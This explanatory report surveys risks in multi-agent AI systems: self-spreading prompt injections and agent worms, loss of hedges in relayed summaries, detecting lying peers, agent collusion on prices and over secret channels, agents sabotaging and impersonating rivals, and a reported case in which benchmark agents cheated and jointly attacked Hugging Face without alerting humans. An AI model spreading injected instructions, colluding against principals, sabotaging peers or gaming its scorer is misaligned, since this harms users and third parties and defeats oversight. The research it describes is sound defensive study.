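A fondness for whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and those agents began designing software to translate whale sounds. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Messages alone could therefore change what a teammate worked on and wrote down, but the first agent did much of the persuading directly.

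A second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents talked for up to ten turns each, then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. Each infected agent then met a new one. Beliefs changed as agents put them into their own words. A message about AI rights, for example, became a general invitation to treat other minds with respect, and that milder version kept spreading. The most durable versions included an order to copy the text exactly.

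Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested instructions to take specific actions, from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. An agent that had saved such an instruction in the file its harness loads at startup infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% if the agent had saved the instruction in any other file, mostly because it never mentioned the subject again. A message can pass an instruction to a new agent, but the instruction is unlikely to spread much further unless that agent saves it in its startup file.

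Newer or stronger models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action instructions and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with their own tasks spread the instructions less, often because those tasks distracted them.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers developed new versions of the ideas to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the instruction from its files. Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*, where the strongest one that Zhang and colleagues tested reduced the attack's success rate on four models from 65% to 37%. The studies used different models and attacks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that the *AgentWorm* instructions could end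 up in the same file as the warning, and agents then tended to follow whichever gave them more definite steps.

### How the shape of the network matters

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two arrangements of the coding team. In the first, the infected agent could write to all its teammates. In the second, it could write to only one, which could then write to the rest. Ideas spread much less in the second arrangement because they usually failed to get past the agent in the middle. The ideas had been developed in the first arrangement, though, so an attacker who prepared for the second might do better.

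Lee and Tiwari found that their self-replicating attack was about 20% less successful when each agent could read only part of the message history than when every agent could read all of it. With a shared history, one resistant agent doesn't stop the attack from spreading, because later agents can still read the original prompt.

The simple formula can underestimate R when a few agents have far more contacts than average. Suppose 9,000 agents have 2 contacts each and 1,000 have 40. The average is 5.8, so at *q* = 0.05 the formula gives R = 0.29. But the well-connected agents have 69% of the connections, so an infection that follows connections at random will usually reach one of them, which then has 39 other contacts to infect. Accounting for this raises R to about 1.4, so the infection can grow.

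*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that in scale-free networks, which have a few very large hubs, the success rate needed for an outbreak falls towards zero. This result comes from the mathematics of epidemics, and nobody has yet measured it in a large network of deployed agents. The larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* show the same tendency, though. In them, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Checking the files and agents that reach the most readers could therefore prevent a large share of infections with relatively little effort.

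In the *AgentWorm* projection, the infection died out with one contact per cycle if people also cleaned up half the infected agents each cycle. With two or more contacts, it persisted at the same cleanup rate. A company may struggle to keep contacts that low, because agents need to reach one another to share work.

### Has it happened outside tests?

The most realistic test took place on a platform inside Microsoft, where more than 100 agents represented real people and had been running for weeks. Microsoft Research sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to reveal private data about its user's wallet, choose another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their limits on tool use. It caused over 100 model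 calls, which the agents' users paid for.

This was still a deliberate attack by researchers on a closed platform, and six agents are too few to estimate a rate. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, so newer models might behave differently.

Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, is a more natural place for such an attack to spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts there in 72 hours containing prompt injections aimed at AI readers, though a post can contain an injection without any agent copying it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages on Moltbook but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also built a local imitation of the site, where their method failed to produce an idea that spread through posts. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the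 attack. A version that also used a malicious install script had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash.

Self-replicating injections have also appeared without a human designing them. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI found that they emerged while it was training its models against attacks and copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. The tools in that training were simulated, and OpenAI observed no effects outside the training.

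None of this amounts to a known outbreak among deployed agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues think the present risk is limited, partly because attackers often have easier options. On a site where any post can reach any agent, for instance, it may be easier to post the same message thousands of times than to write one that spreads by itself. Self-replication becomes more useful when the agent with valuable permissions is several hops away from anything an outsider can reach, as might happen inside a large company.

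Helpful ideas can spread by the same routes. On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

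## How well agents detect peers that are mistaken or lying

A mistake can spread between agents without any attacker. Suppose a customer tells the shop that a kettle "may have been cracked" when it arrived. The support agent summarizes this for the payments agent as "item arrived cracked". The payments agent refunds the customer and tells a purchasing agent that the supplier sent a cracked kettle, and the purchasing agent demands the money back from the supplier. Each agent described the previous message fairly well, but the shop is now making a claim against another company based on a customer's guess.

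*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains why this happens so easily. An agent has to commit to something definite, such as a search query, a plan or a value in a form, before the next one can act. The next agent receives that result without the doubts behind it, and later treats it as settled. For example, a "condition on arrival" box on a form has room for "cracked" but perhaps not for "cracked, according to a customer who wasn't sure".

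### What a summary leaves out

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured this loss with a version of the telephone game. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instruction, and the process continued for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains and tracked 26 details from the article.

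On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the others were lost in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges had a half-life of one step, although the statements they qualified often lasted much longer. A councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could therefore become a plain statement that it would increase. The article contained only two hedges, so this is weak evidence for an exact rate.

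In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, in tones from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts' certainty started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended near 4.4 for all of them after relaying. The two most hesitant texts gained 1.7 points on average, and the three most assertive lost 2.3. Relaying a claim therefore doesn't always make it sound more certain. But a guess and a well-established finding end up sounding about equally sure, so a receiving agent can learn little from a message's tone.

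Few real systems pass a message along 100 times, and telling the model to share the important parts encourages it to leave things out. But the loss of hedges matters even in short chains, because it starts with the first summary.

When a relayed reply leaves out the original agent's doubt, measuring the relaying model's uncertainty may not recover it. *Lost in Communication* tested this with an orchestrator that relayed a subagent's reply, applying four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents and using three open-weight models. The two agents' scores were only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was fixed. An orchestrator can be confident that it is repeating a reply correctly even when the subagent was guessing.

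### Do later agents correct the error?

Developers often add reviewer agents to a team, hoping to catch mistakes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used frameworks by giving the first agent instructions that included one plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. In five of the six, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even where some agents were reviewers or quality testers.

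How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks where a manager hands out work, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Xie and colleagues also found that a correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of tainted work, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at the sixth. This is partly true by definition, since a later correction always leaves more time for the error to be repeated. The set-up also made the error more likely to spread, because models learn to treat such instructions as rules. A peer's casual mistake might not spread as far.

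Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They had agents answer questions on ten subjects, from DNA to the Roman Empire, with each agent seeing the answers given before its own. They split every answer into single claims and scored each claim, with higher scores meaning weaker support from reference facts. Over three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Between one agent and the next, 54.6% of the claims they tracked were corrected or weakened, and 7.3% got worse.

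However, GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first position, and Llama 3 70B's is identical to the average for third, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama always went last. The improvement may therefore reflect the order of the models as well as any correction. Factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and 15.2% of claims were deleted or wrongly "corrected", so some of the apparent progress came from making fewer claims.

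A widely quoted figure for error growth also needs careful interpretation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It scored how much each structure amplified errors in the agents' working steps, using a single agent as the baseline of 1. Teams with a central coordinator scored 4.4, and teams of independent agents scored 17.2.

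Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, against 46.6% for a single agent, so the failure rate rose from about 53% to 63%, far less than a 17-fold increase. The agents in those teams never communicated, so they can't have passed mistakes to one another. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification score no longer predicted performance.

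The damage an error does seems to depend heavily on how many agents receive it at the start. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted factual errors into six kinds of agent team running on three Qwen models. Accuracy fell by about 2–4 percentage points on average when one agent received the error, and by 16–27 points when the error was in the input that all the agents shared. In one team where every agent could write to every other, it dropped from 38% to 8%. If the shop's order database lists the wrong price, adding more agents that read it will not help much.

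### Does debate help?

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which three agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and may revise their own. The researchers gave some of the agents a false passage, but none of the agents was trying to deceive the others. They compared each debate with a simple vote among three copies of the model that did not communicate, where the same number of copies had read the passage.

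When one of the three agents had read the misleading passage, debate was never significantly better than a vote without debate. On moral judgment questions it was 7–12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted. Debate helped when two or all three agents had read the passage, by up to 24 points when the agents voted on the answer, though one of the three models often did not benefit.

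Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than any other dissenter's. But it disagreed more often, and others adopted its answer more when it spoke last (24–62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0–17%). Becker and colleagues also added a verifier that listed unsupported claims before the vote. The verifier changed some answers but never raised accuracy, perhaps because the agents had already stated their conclusions.

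These debates used the passages that most effectively misled a single model, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm. The comparison with a silent vote is still useful, because a team can look robust just because it has more agents that never saw the error.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose the payments agent asks three peers whether the shop owes a refund, and each peer is wrong 20% of the time. If they err independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

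0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104

The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one peer. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the payments agent gains no accuracy by asking more than one. If they share a source on half the questions and judge the rest independently, the majority is wrong 15.2% of the time.

Unanimous answers can be even more misleading. When three independent peers agree, which happens 52% of the time, they are wrong in only 1.5% of cases. Three peers that always err together agree every time and are wrong in 20% of cases. When the payments agent receives three matching answers, it can use the signatures to verify that three different agents sent them, but not that the agents reached their answers separately.

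Real models often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors explain only part of this, since the vote also gave weaker models equal weight. But if 15 models each erred independently 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong on only about 0.4% of yes-or-no questions.

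Using models from different companies may not prevent agents from sharing errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, but in an exploratory sample of 46 questions.

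Before relying on a second model's opinion, a developer can check how often the two models make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one model is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If at least one model is wrong on 30 questions and they share a wrong answer on 12 of them, the measure is 40%. It is lower when the models fail on different questions or give different wrong answers to the same question.

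#### Agents that make the same choices

Agents running on one model can make the same choices even when there is no correct answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate working copy of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, told only to make something impressive, more than half the agents built one of two kinds of program. The agents in this group could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

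This similarity means that many agents can make the same poor decision. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all began asking for access about 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The same study's pricing game shows that similar agents can also settle on the same price without exchanging messages.

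Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. But a company that creates ten subagents from one model and gives them the same documents removes most of that variety.

### Finding the scout that lies

Anthropic also tested whether Claude models could detect a peer that lied. In each run, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as the speed of one route, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

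The listener could work this out because the scouts' reports partly overlapped. Suppose three scouts cover the north road. Two report that it is fast and the third reports that it is slow, which could be an honest mistake. If the third scout keeps contradicting the other two over the next few decisions, the listener has good reason to ignore it.

Anthropic compared the models with a fixed policy that averaged every report, including the liar's, and another that excluded the liar as soon as its reports had contradicted those of two other scouts. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on the routing decisions stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better, and the same ordering held across several scenarios.

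The Sonnet models had the information they needed to find the liar but did not make good enough use of it.

The conditions made detection fairly easy. Three scouts were honest, the liar did not change its behaviour to avoid detection, and the listener had many chances to compare reports. A peer that told the truth for months and then lied once about a large payment would leave no such pattern of contradictions. Excluding any scout that contradicts two others can also remove an honest one, for example if the other two relied on the same faulty map.

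### Trusting the one member who knows

A group can also fail by ignoring a member who is right. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. *Consilience* also cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that human groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. They were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

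*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts hidden-profile tasks for agents. In these tasks, members can't reach the right answer from their own information, but the group can by pooling what its members know. To check that tasks fit this description, the researchers treated a task as too hard if agents with all the facts got it right less than about 80% of the time, and as too easy if agents with partial information got it right more than about 20% of the time before any discussion.

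In Anthropic's version, four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone, making an investment or buying a property. The facts they all shared supported the wrong option, while facts that only individual members knew decisively supported the right one. Suppose all four know that one candidate has more experience, and only one knows that this candidate has lost a required licence. For the group to choose correctly, that member has to realize that the fact settles the question and mention it, and the others have to give it more weight than everything they already agree on.

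The agents discussed the decision and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often the right option won a majority.

| Who decided | How often the right option won |
|---|---|
| Four agents on Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Four agents on another Claude model | 17–36%, depending on the model |
| One agent with all the facts | Near 100% |

Four agents choosing by coin toss would give the right option at least three votes 31% of the time. Most of the models did about that well or worse, even though a single agent with all the facts would almost always decide correctly, so the difficulty was in combining the facts.

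These figures can't show how much of the failure was due to distrust. A group also fails if the member with the decisive fact never mentions it, or mentions it once and gives in when the others disagree. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in both ways.

### Why general suspicion is not enough

If agents believed a peer's report only when a second peer confirmed it, they would reject many of the liar's reports in the scout experiment, because the scouts' areas overlap. But in the hiring decision, they would also discard the one fact that matters, because nobody else can confirm that the candidate has lost the licence. Telling agents to be more trusting would help the group accept the lone member's fact but leave the listener more exposed to the liar.

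*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how agents respond when users challenge them, draws a useful distinction between an agent's overall readiness to give way and its ability to tell a valid correction from manipulation. Suppose an agent accepts 90% of true reports and 50% of false ones. After a stern warning, it accepts 50% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. By the standard measure in signal detection theory, the warning has made the agent harder to convince but no better at telling true reports from false ones. An agent with better judgment might accept 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones.

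In their debates, Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and by up to 28 points when the last speaker's answer decided. When the passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting. These agents could compare the passage with what they already knew about the question, so a warning could prompt them to check it. The result may not apply to Anthropic's groups, whose members had no prior knowledge they could use to check a fact that only one of them held.

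Mythos 5's results in both experiments suggest that an agent can both resist a liar and listen to a lone member. An agent could notice the difference between the two cases, because the lying scout contradicts what other scouts report about the same road, while the member who knows about the licence disputes the others' conclusion but none of their facts. Anthropic reports that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus isn't always evidence. The models didn't tend to act on this without a prompt.

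People also rely on a source's history. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes being able to monitor other people's reliability and motives as central to learning selectively from them. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could use such a history, with one peer that was always right and another always wrong. Further training consistently made models better at using their peers' answers on mathematics and programming problems.

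Few real peers are so easy to classify. In the earlier example, the shop's support agent sent 990 proper refund requests and 10 that attackers had prompted. Its record is 99% good, which is a reason to keep working with it, but the payments agent can't tell from that record which ten requests to refuse.

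## When authenticated agents collude

So far, every peer that misled the payments agent did so without its cooperation. Suppose instead that the shop rates both agents on speed, and the payments agent finds that it can improve its rating by immediately paying the support agent's exaggerated breakage claims. Every request and reply has a genuine signature, but the two agents are spending the shop's money to raise their ratings.

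Collusion is cooperation between agents against the interests of their principals or of third parties. The shop's agents are cheating their principal, but when rival sellers' agents keep prices high together, the principals gain at their customers' expense. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that the organization running the agents typically benefits from this second kind of collusion, and so has little reason to look for it.

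| Form | How the agents coordinate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | They exchange messages and settle on a plan | Two sellers' agents agree never to charge less than $15 |
| Tacit coordination | They watch one another's actions and adjust | Each agent learns that rivals match every price cut, and stops cutting |
| Unapproved group effort | An agent joins work that other agents have started and no principal has asked for | An agent finds a message board and takes on a job posted there |

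Colluding agents pass identity checks in all three cases because they are who they claim to be. A signature can even help an agent collude, by confirming that a proposed price floor came from the rival's real pricing agent. In tacit coordination, there may be no message to check.

Identity is more useful afterwards, for working out who did what. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organization sign a record of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity system link every agent to a principal. An investigator could then combine the records of several companies and see whose agent first suggested the price floor. A signed record doesn't prove that an action happened, but it commits the organization to that account. Lasting identities also stop an agent with a history of misconduct from returning under a new name.

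### Fixing prices

Concerns about collusion between pricing programs predate language models. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after sellers adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no way to message one another. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs in a simulated market kept prices high and punished a rival that cut them. Later experiments found that language models also set high prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Oversight could reduce the collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure sometimes kept coordinating while a regulator watched.

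In 2026, Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximizing its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

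The agreed floors are clear evidence of collusion, but the matched prices are harder to interpret. Sellers with equal costs and identical goods should also end up at the same price when they compete hard, because each undercuts the others until the price is close to cost. With a wholesale price of 10, matched prices of 10.01 would suggest competition and matched prices of 15 would not. Anthropic calls the result collusion but doesn't report what the matched prices were. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, which could produce matching prices without any strategy.

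#### Would anyone punish a cheat?

A price agreement gives each seller a reason to break it. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of π equally in each round. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes almost all of π for one round, and earns nothing afterwards if they respond with a permanent price war. If the seller values next round's profit at δ times this round's, keeping the agreement pays when:

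π / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With three sellers, δ must be at least 0.67, and with eight it must be at least 0.875. The members of a larger group must therefore be more patient. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that the collusive premium among patient language-model agents fell from 36% with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. Mixing different kinds of agent also weakened collusion, and pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one left a premium of 10%.

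The threat of a price war matters only if the other agents would carry it out. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running simulated market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. They then compared the rival's next move in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also moves to 1.63. Even a rival that maximizes only its current profit would match 29–44% of the cut, so Tran and Yu looked for a stronger response that also made the cut unprofitable.

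The simple learning programs in earlier research punished cheating by cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheat had. Of the nine prompted language-model agents in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, and just two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Other agents often followed fixed habits. For example, Qwen3-8B charged well above the monopoly price at first, but close to it when the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, which changed only the currency unit.

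*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by contrast, argues for measuring outcomes, because they are what matter for policy and nothing else is feasible while models remain so opaque. However, Tran and Yu have shown that testing for threats is possible, at least in a simulation. Customers pay the same inflated price whether threats or habit sustain it, but the cause affects the remedy. A company might cure a habit by changing its agent's instructions, whereas if threats sustain the price, rivals would still punish an agent that had become willing to cut it.

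Even an explicit agreement between agents can be weak without enforcement. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices after learning that they would share a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The agents didn't need verified identities to make a deal, and the others could not have predicted whether the proposer would keep to the minimum just by knowing who it was.

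### Private channels inside a team

Agents can also collude when they are supposed to be working together. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, define this by the damage to the team's goal. Let *F* measure how well the whole team does, and let *x*\* be the choices its members make in normal operation. A group *S* within the team is colluding, by at least an amount Δ > 0, if its choices *x*ₛ lead to:

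*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*ₛ, *x*₋ₛ) ≥ Δ

Here *x*₋ₛ stands for everyone else's choices, which the calculation holds fixed. The definition can be applied without knowing what the agents intend, but two agents that make the same honest mistake could also satisfy it.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a team a secret channel and tested nineteen models. The pair gained an advantage over its teammates with 15 of the models when told to maximize its own joint reward, and with 11 when given no such instruction. The researchers conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted.

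That conclusion is stronger than the count supports. The researchers counted any advantage above zero, so if the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a gain by chance. At least 11 of the 19 would show one about a third of the time, and at least 15 would about 1% of the time. In one example the researchers label as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

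The agents' messages were an unreliable guide to their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". When the pair was not told to collude, its messages looked clearly more collusive in only two models, although its advantage rose in eleven. Even if every message were signed, someone reviewing them could therefore blame some agents for things they never did and miss others that gained at their teammates' expense.

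The agents' legitimate powers also affected how well they colluded. In a simulated hospital network, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their hidden aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments. The supplies agent's job already gave it control over what the others needed, so it didn't need to steal any authority.

Agents in competition can be much more open about their pacts. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, in which two players had accepted a secret channel. The pairs sent 1,869 messages, about 60 per game, and made explicit pacts against the other players in every game. Because the analysis covered only pairs that had accepted the channel, it does not show how often agents choose to collude. A bluffing game also gives agents an obvious reason to scheme.

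### Agents that disguise their work as a rival's

Credentials do help when one agent impersonates another. In a different experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one shared server and four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed, and they soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them.

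The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One agent on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it running. If each program had been required to sign its status reports with its owner's key, the script could have detected the impersonation. Signatures would also help a person who found the malicious code identify the agent that planted it.

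Such a system would have to keep the keys out of the agents' reach. At least one agent noted that it had full administrator rights on the server, and an agent with those rights could probably read a rival's key if the key was stored there. Signatures would also not prevent the lockouts, because the agents used permissions they really had.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

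In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents called a truce and held a tournament to compare how well the three versions performed. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the losing agents stopped following their users' instructions. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to abandon, and a user who needed the TypeScript version might well call that collusion.

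### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the largest known case of agents joining an unapproved effort. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

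OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a test program using one specified flaw, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a store of software packages, and on July 8 one agent started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

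The agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers to their tasks, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Many hoped to find out on Hugging Face how this scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

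| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work, or to divide the labour | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

METR didn't check these classifications in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The classifications suggest that most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for a goal they already had, and that direct orders played a smaller part.

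Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. This timing also suggests that news of the attack's progress may have recruited more agents than any command did. But these agents had found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, and most ran on the same model, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how readily an agent with an ordinary task would join such an effort.

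The agents' other projects provide better evidence of recruitment. One agent became a major coordinator, and in a sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. It appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit agreed, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent argued that the recruit had no chance of a good score anyway, that the results could save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The recruit's reasoning indicates that it gave in. It had little to gain from the experiment, so here the persuasion itself seems to have mattered.

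One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. That would fit the idea that models follow whatever looks like a task. The agents' reasoning also shows that some justified their actions by their peers' behaviour. One recognized that the attack was outside its task but continued, noting "task impossible, peers doing it". A peer's example never had this effect in Zhang's experiment, but Zhang's agents had only a report about one peer. The agents on the board had hundreds of active collaborators offering working tools and stolen credentials.

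Agents could also restrain one another. One that had gained access to someone's email account asked the message board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part. But METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

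#### Colluding agents adopt signatures

The agents chose their own names on the board, and anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action nobody wanted. A coordinating agent then published a public key and began signing its messages so others could tell its orders from an impostor's. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

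Most of the attack was over before the colluding agents began using signatures, so signatures can't explain its success. The signatures protected these agents from the same danger an honest company faces, and an order to continue hacking could now carry a valid signature. METR also found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

METR's team could trace virtually any message to its author using OpenAI's records of each agent's work. But at least 7% of the records contained tool results that agents had falsified, though METR found only small tests of this kind. The team also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Their investigation began under an agreement reached on July 29, sixteen days after Hugging Face shut out the last of the attackers.

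## How a receiving agent should weigh another agent's message

When the request to refund order 7731 arrives, the payments agent can pay, refuse or find out more. It can't wait for someone to work out whether the support agent was fooled, mistaken or dishonest. Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of how they want their models to handle instructions, and both descriptions begin with who has the authority to give instructions.

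### Who counts as a principal

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not what kind of entity they are, so another AI agent can be a principal too.

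| Where the text comes from | How Claude should treat it |
|---|---|
| An orchestrator giving a subagent its task | As instructions from an operator or user |
| A subagent reporting back | As information |
| An agent acting for someone else, such as the other side in a negotiation | Courteously, but with no duty to follow its instructions |
| A document, search result or tool result | As information, with more trust in reliable sources |

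The orchestrator therefore has authority over the subagent, but not the other way round. If a subagent returns from a web page with an instruction to forward the user's files, the orchestrator should note the instruction, then decide what to do based on what its own principals asked for. An agent that followed this rule would have resisted Unit 42's research assistant, which got a financial assistant to buy shares by suggesting the purchase in its replies.

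The rule protects subagents less. If the orchestrator is already following an attacker's text, the subagent receives the attacker's instruction from its own principal. This happened when He and colleagues got Codex to assign a subagent to start an unsafe server. Under the constitution, a Claude subagent in that position would be right to treat the orchestrator as its operator or user.

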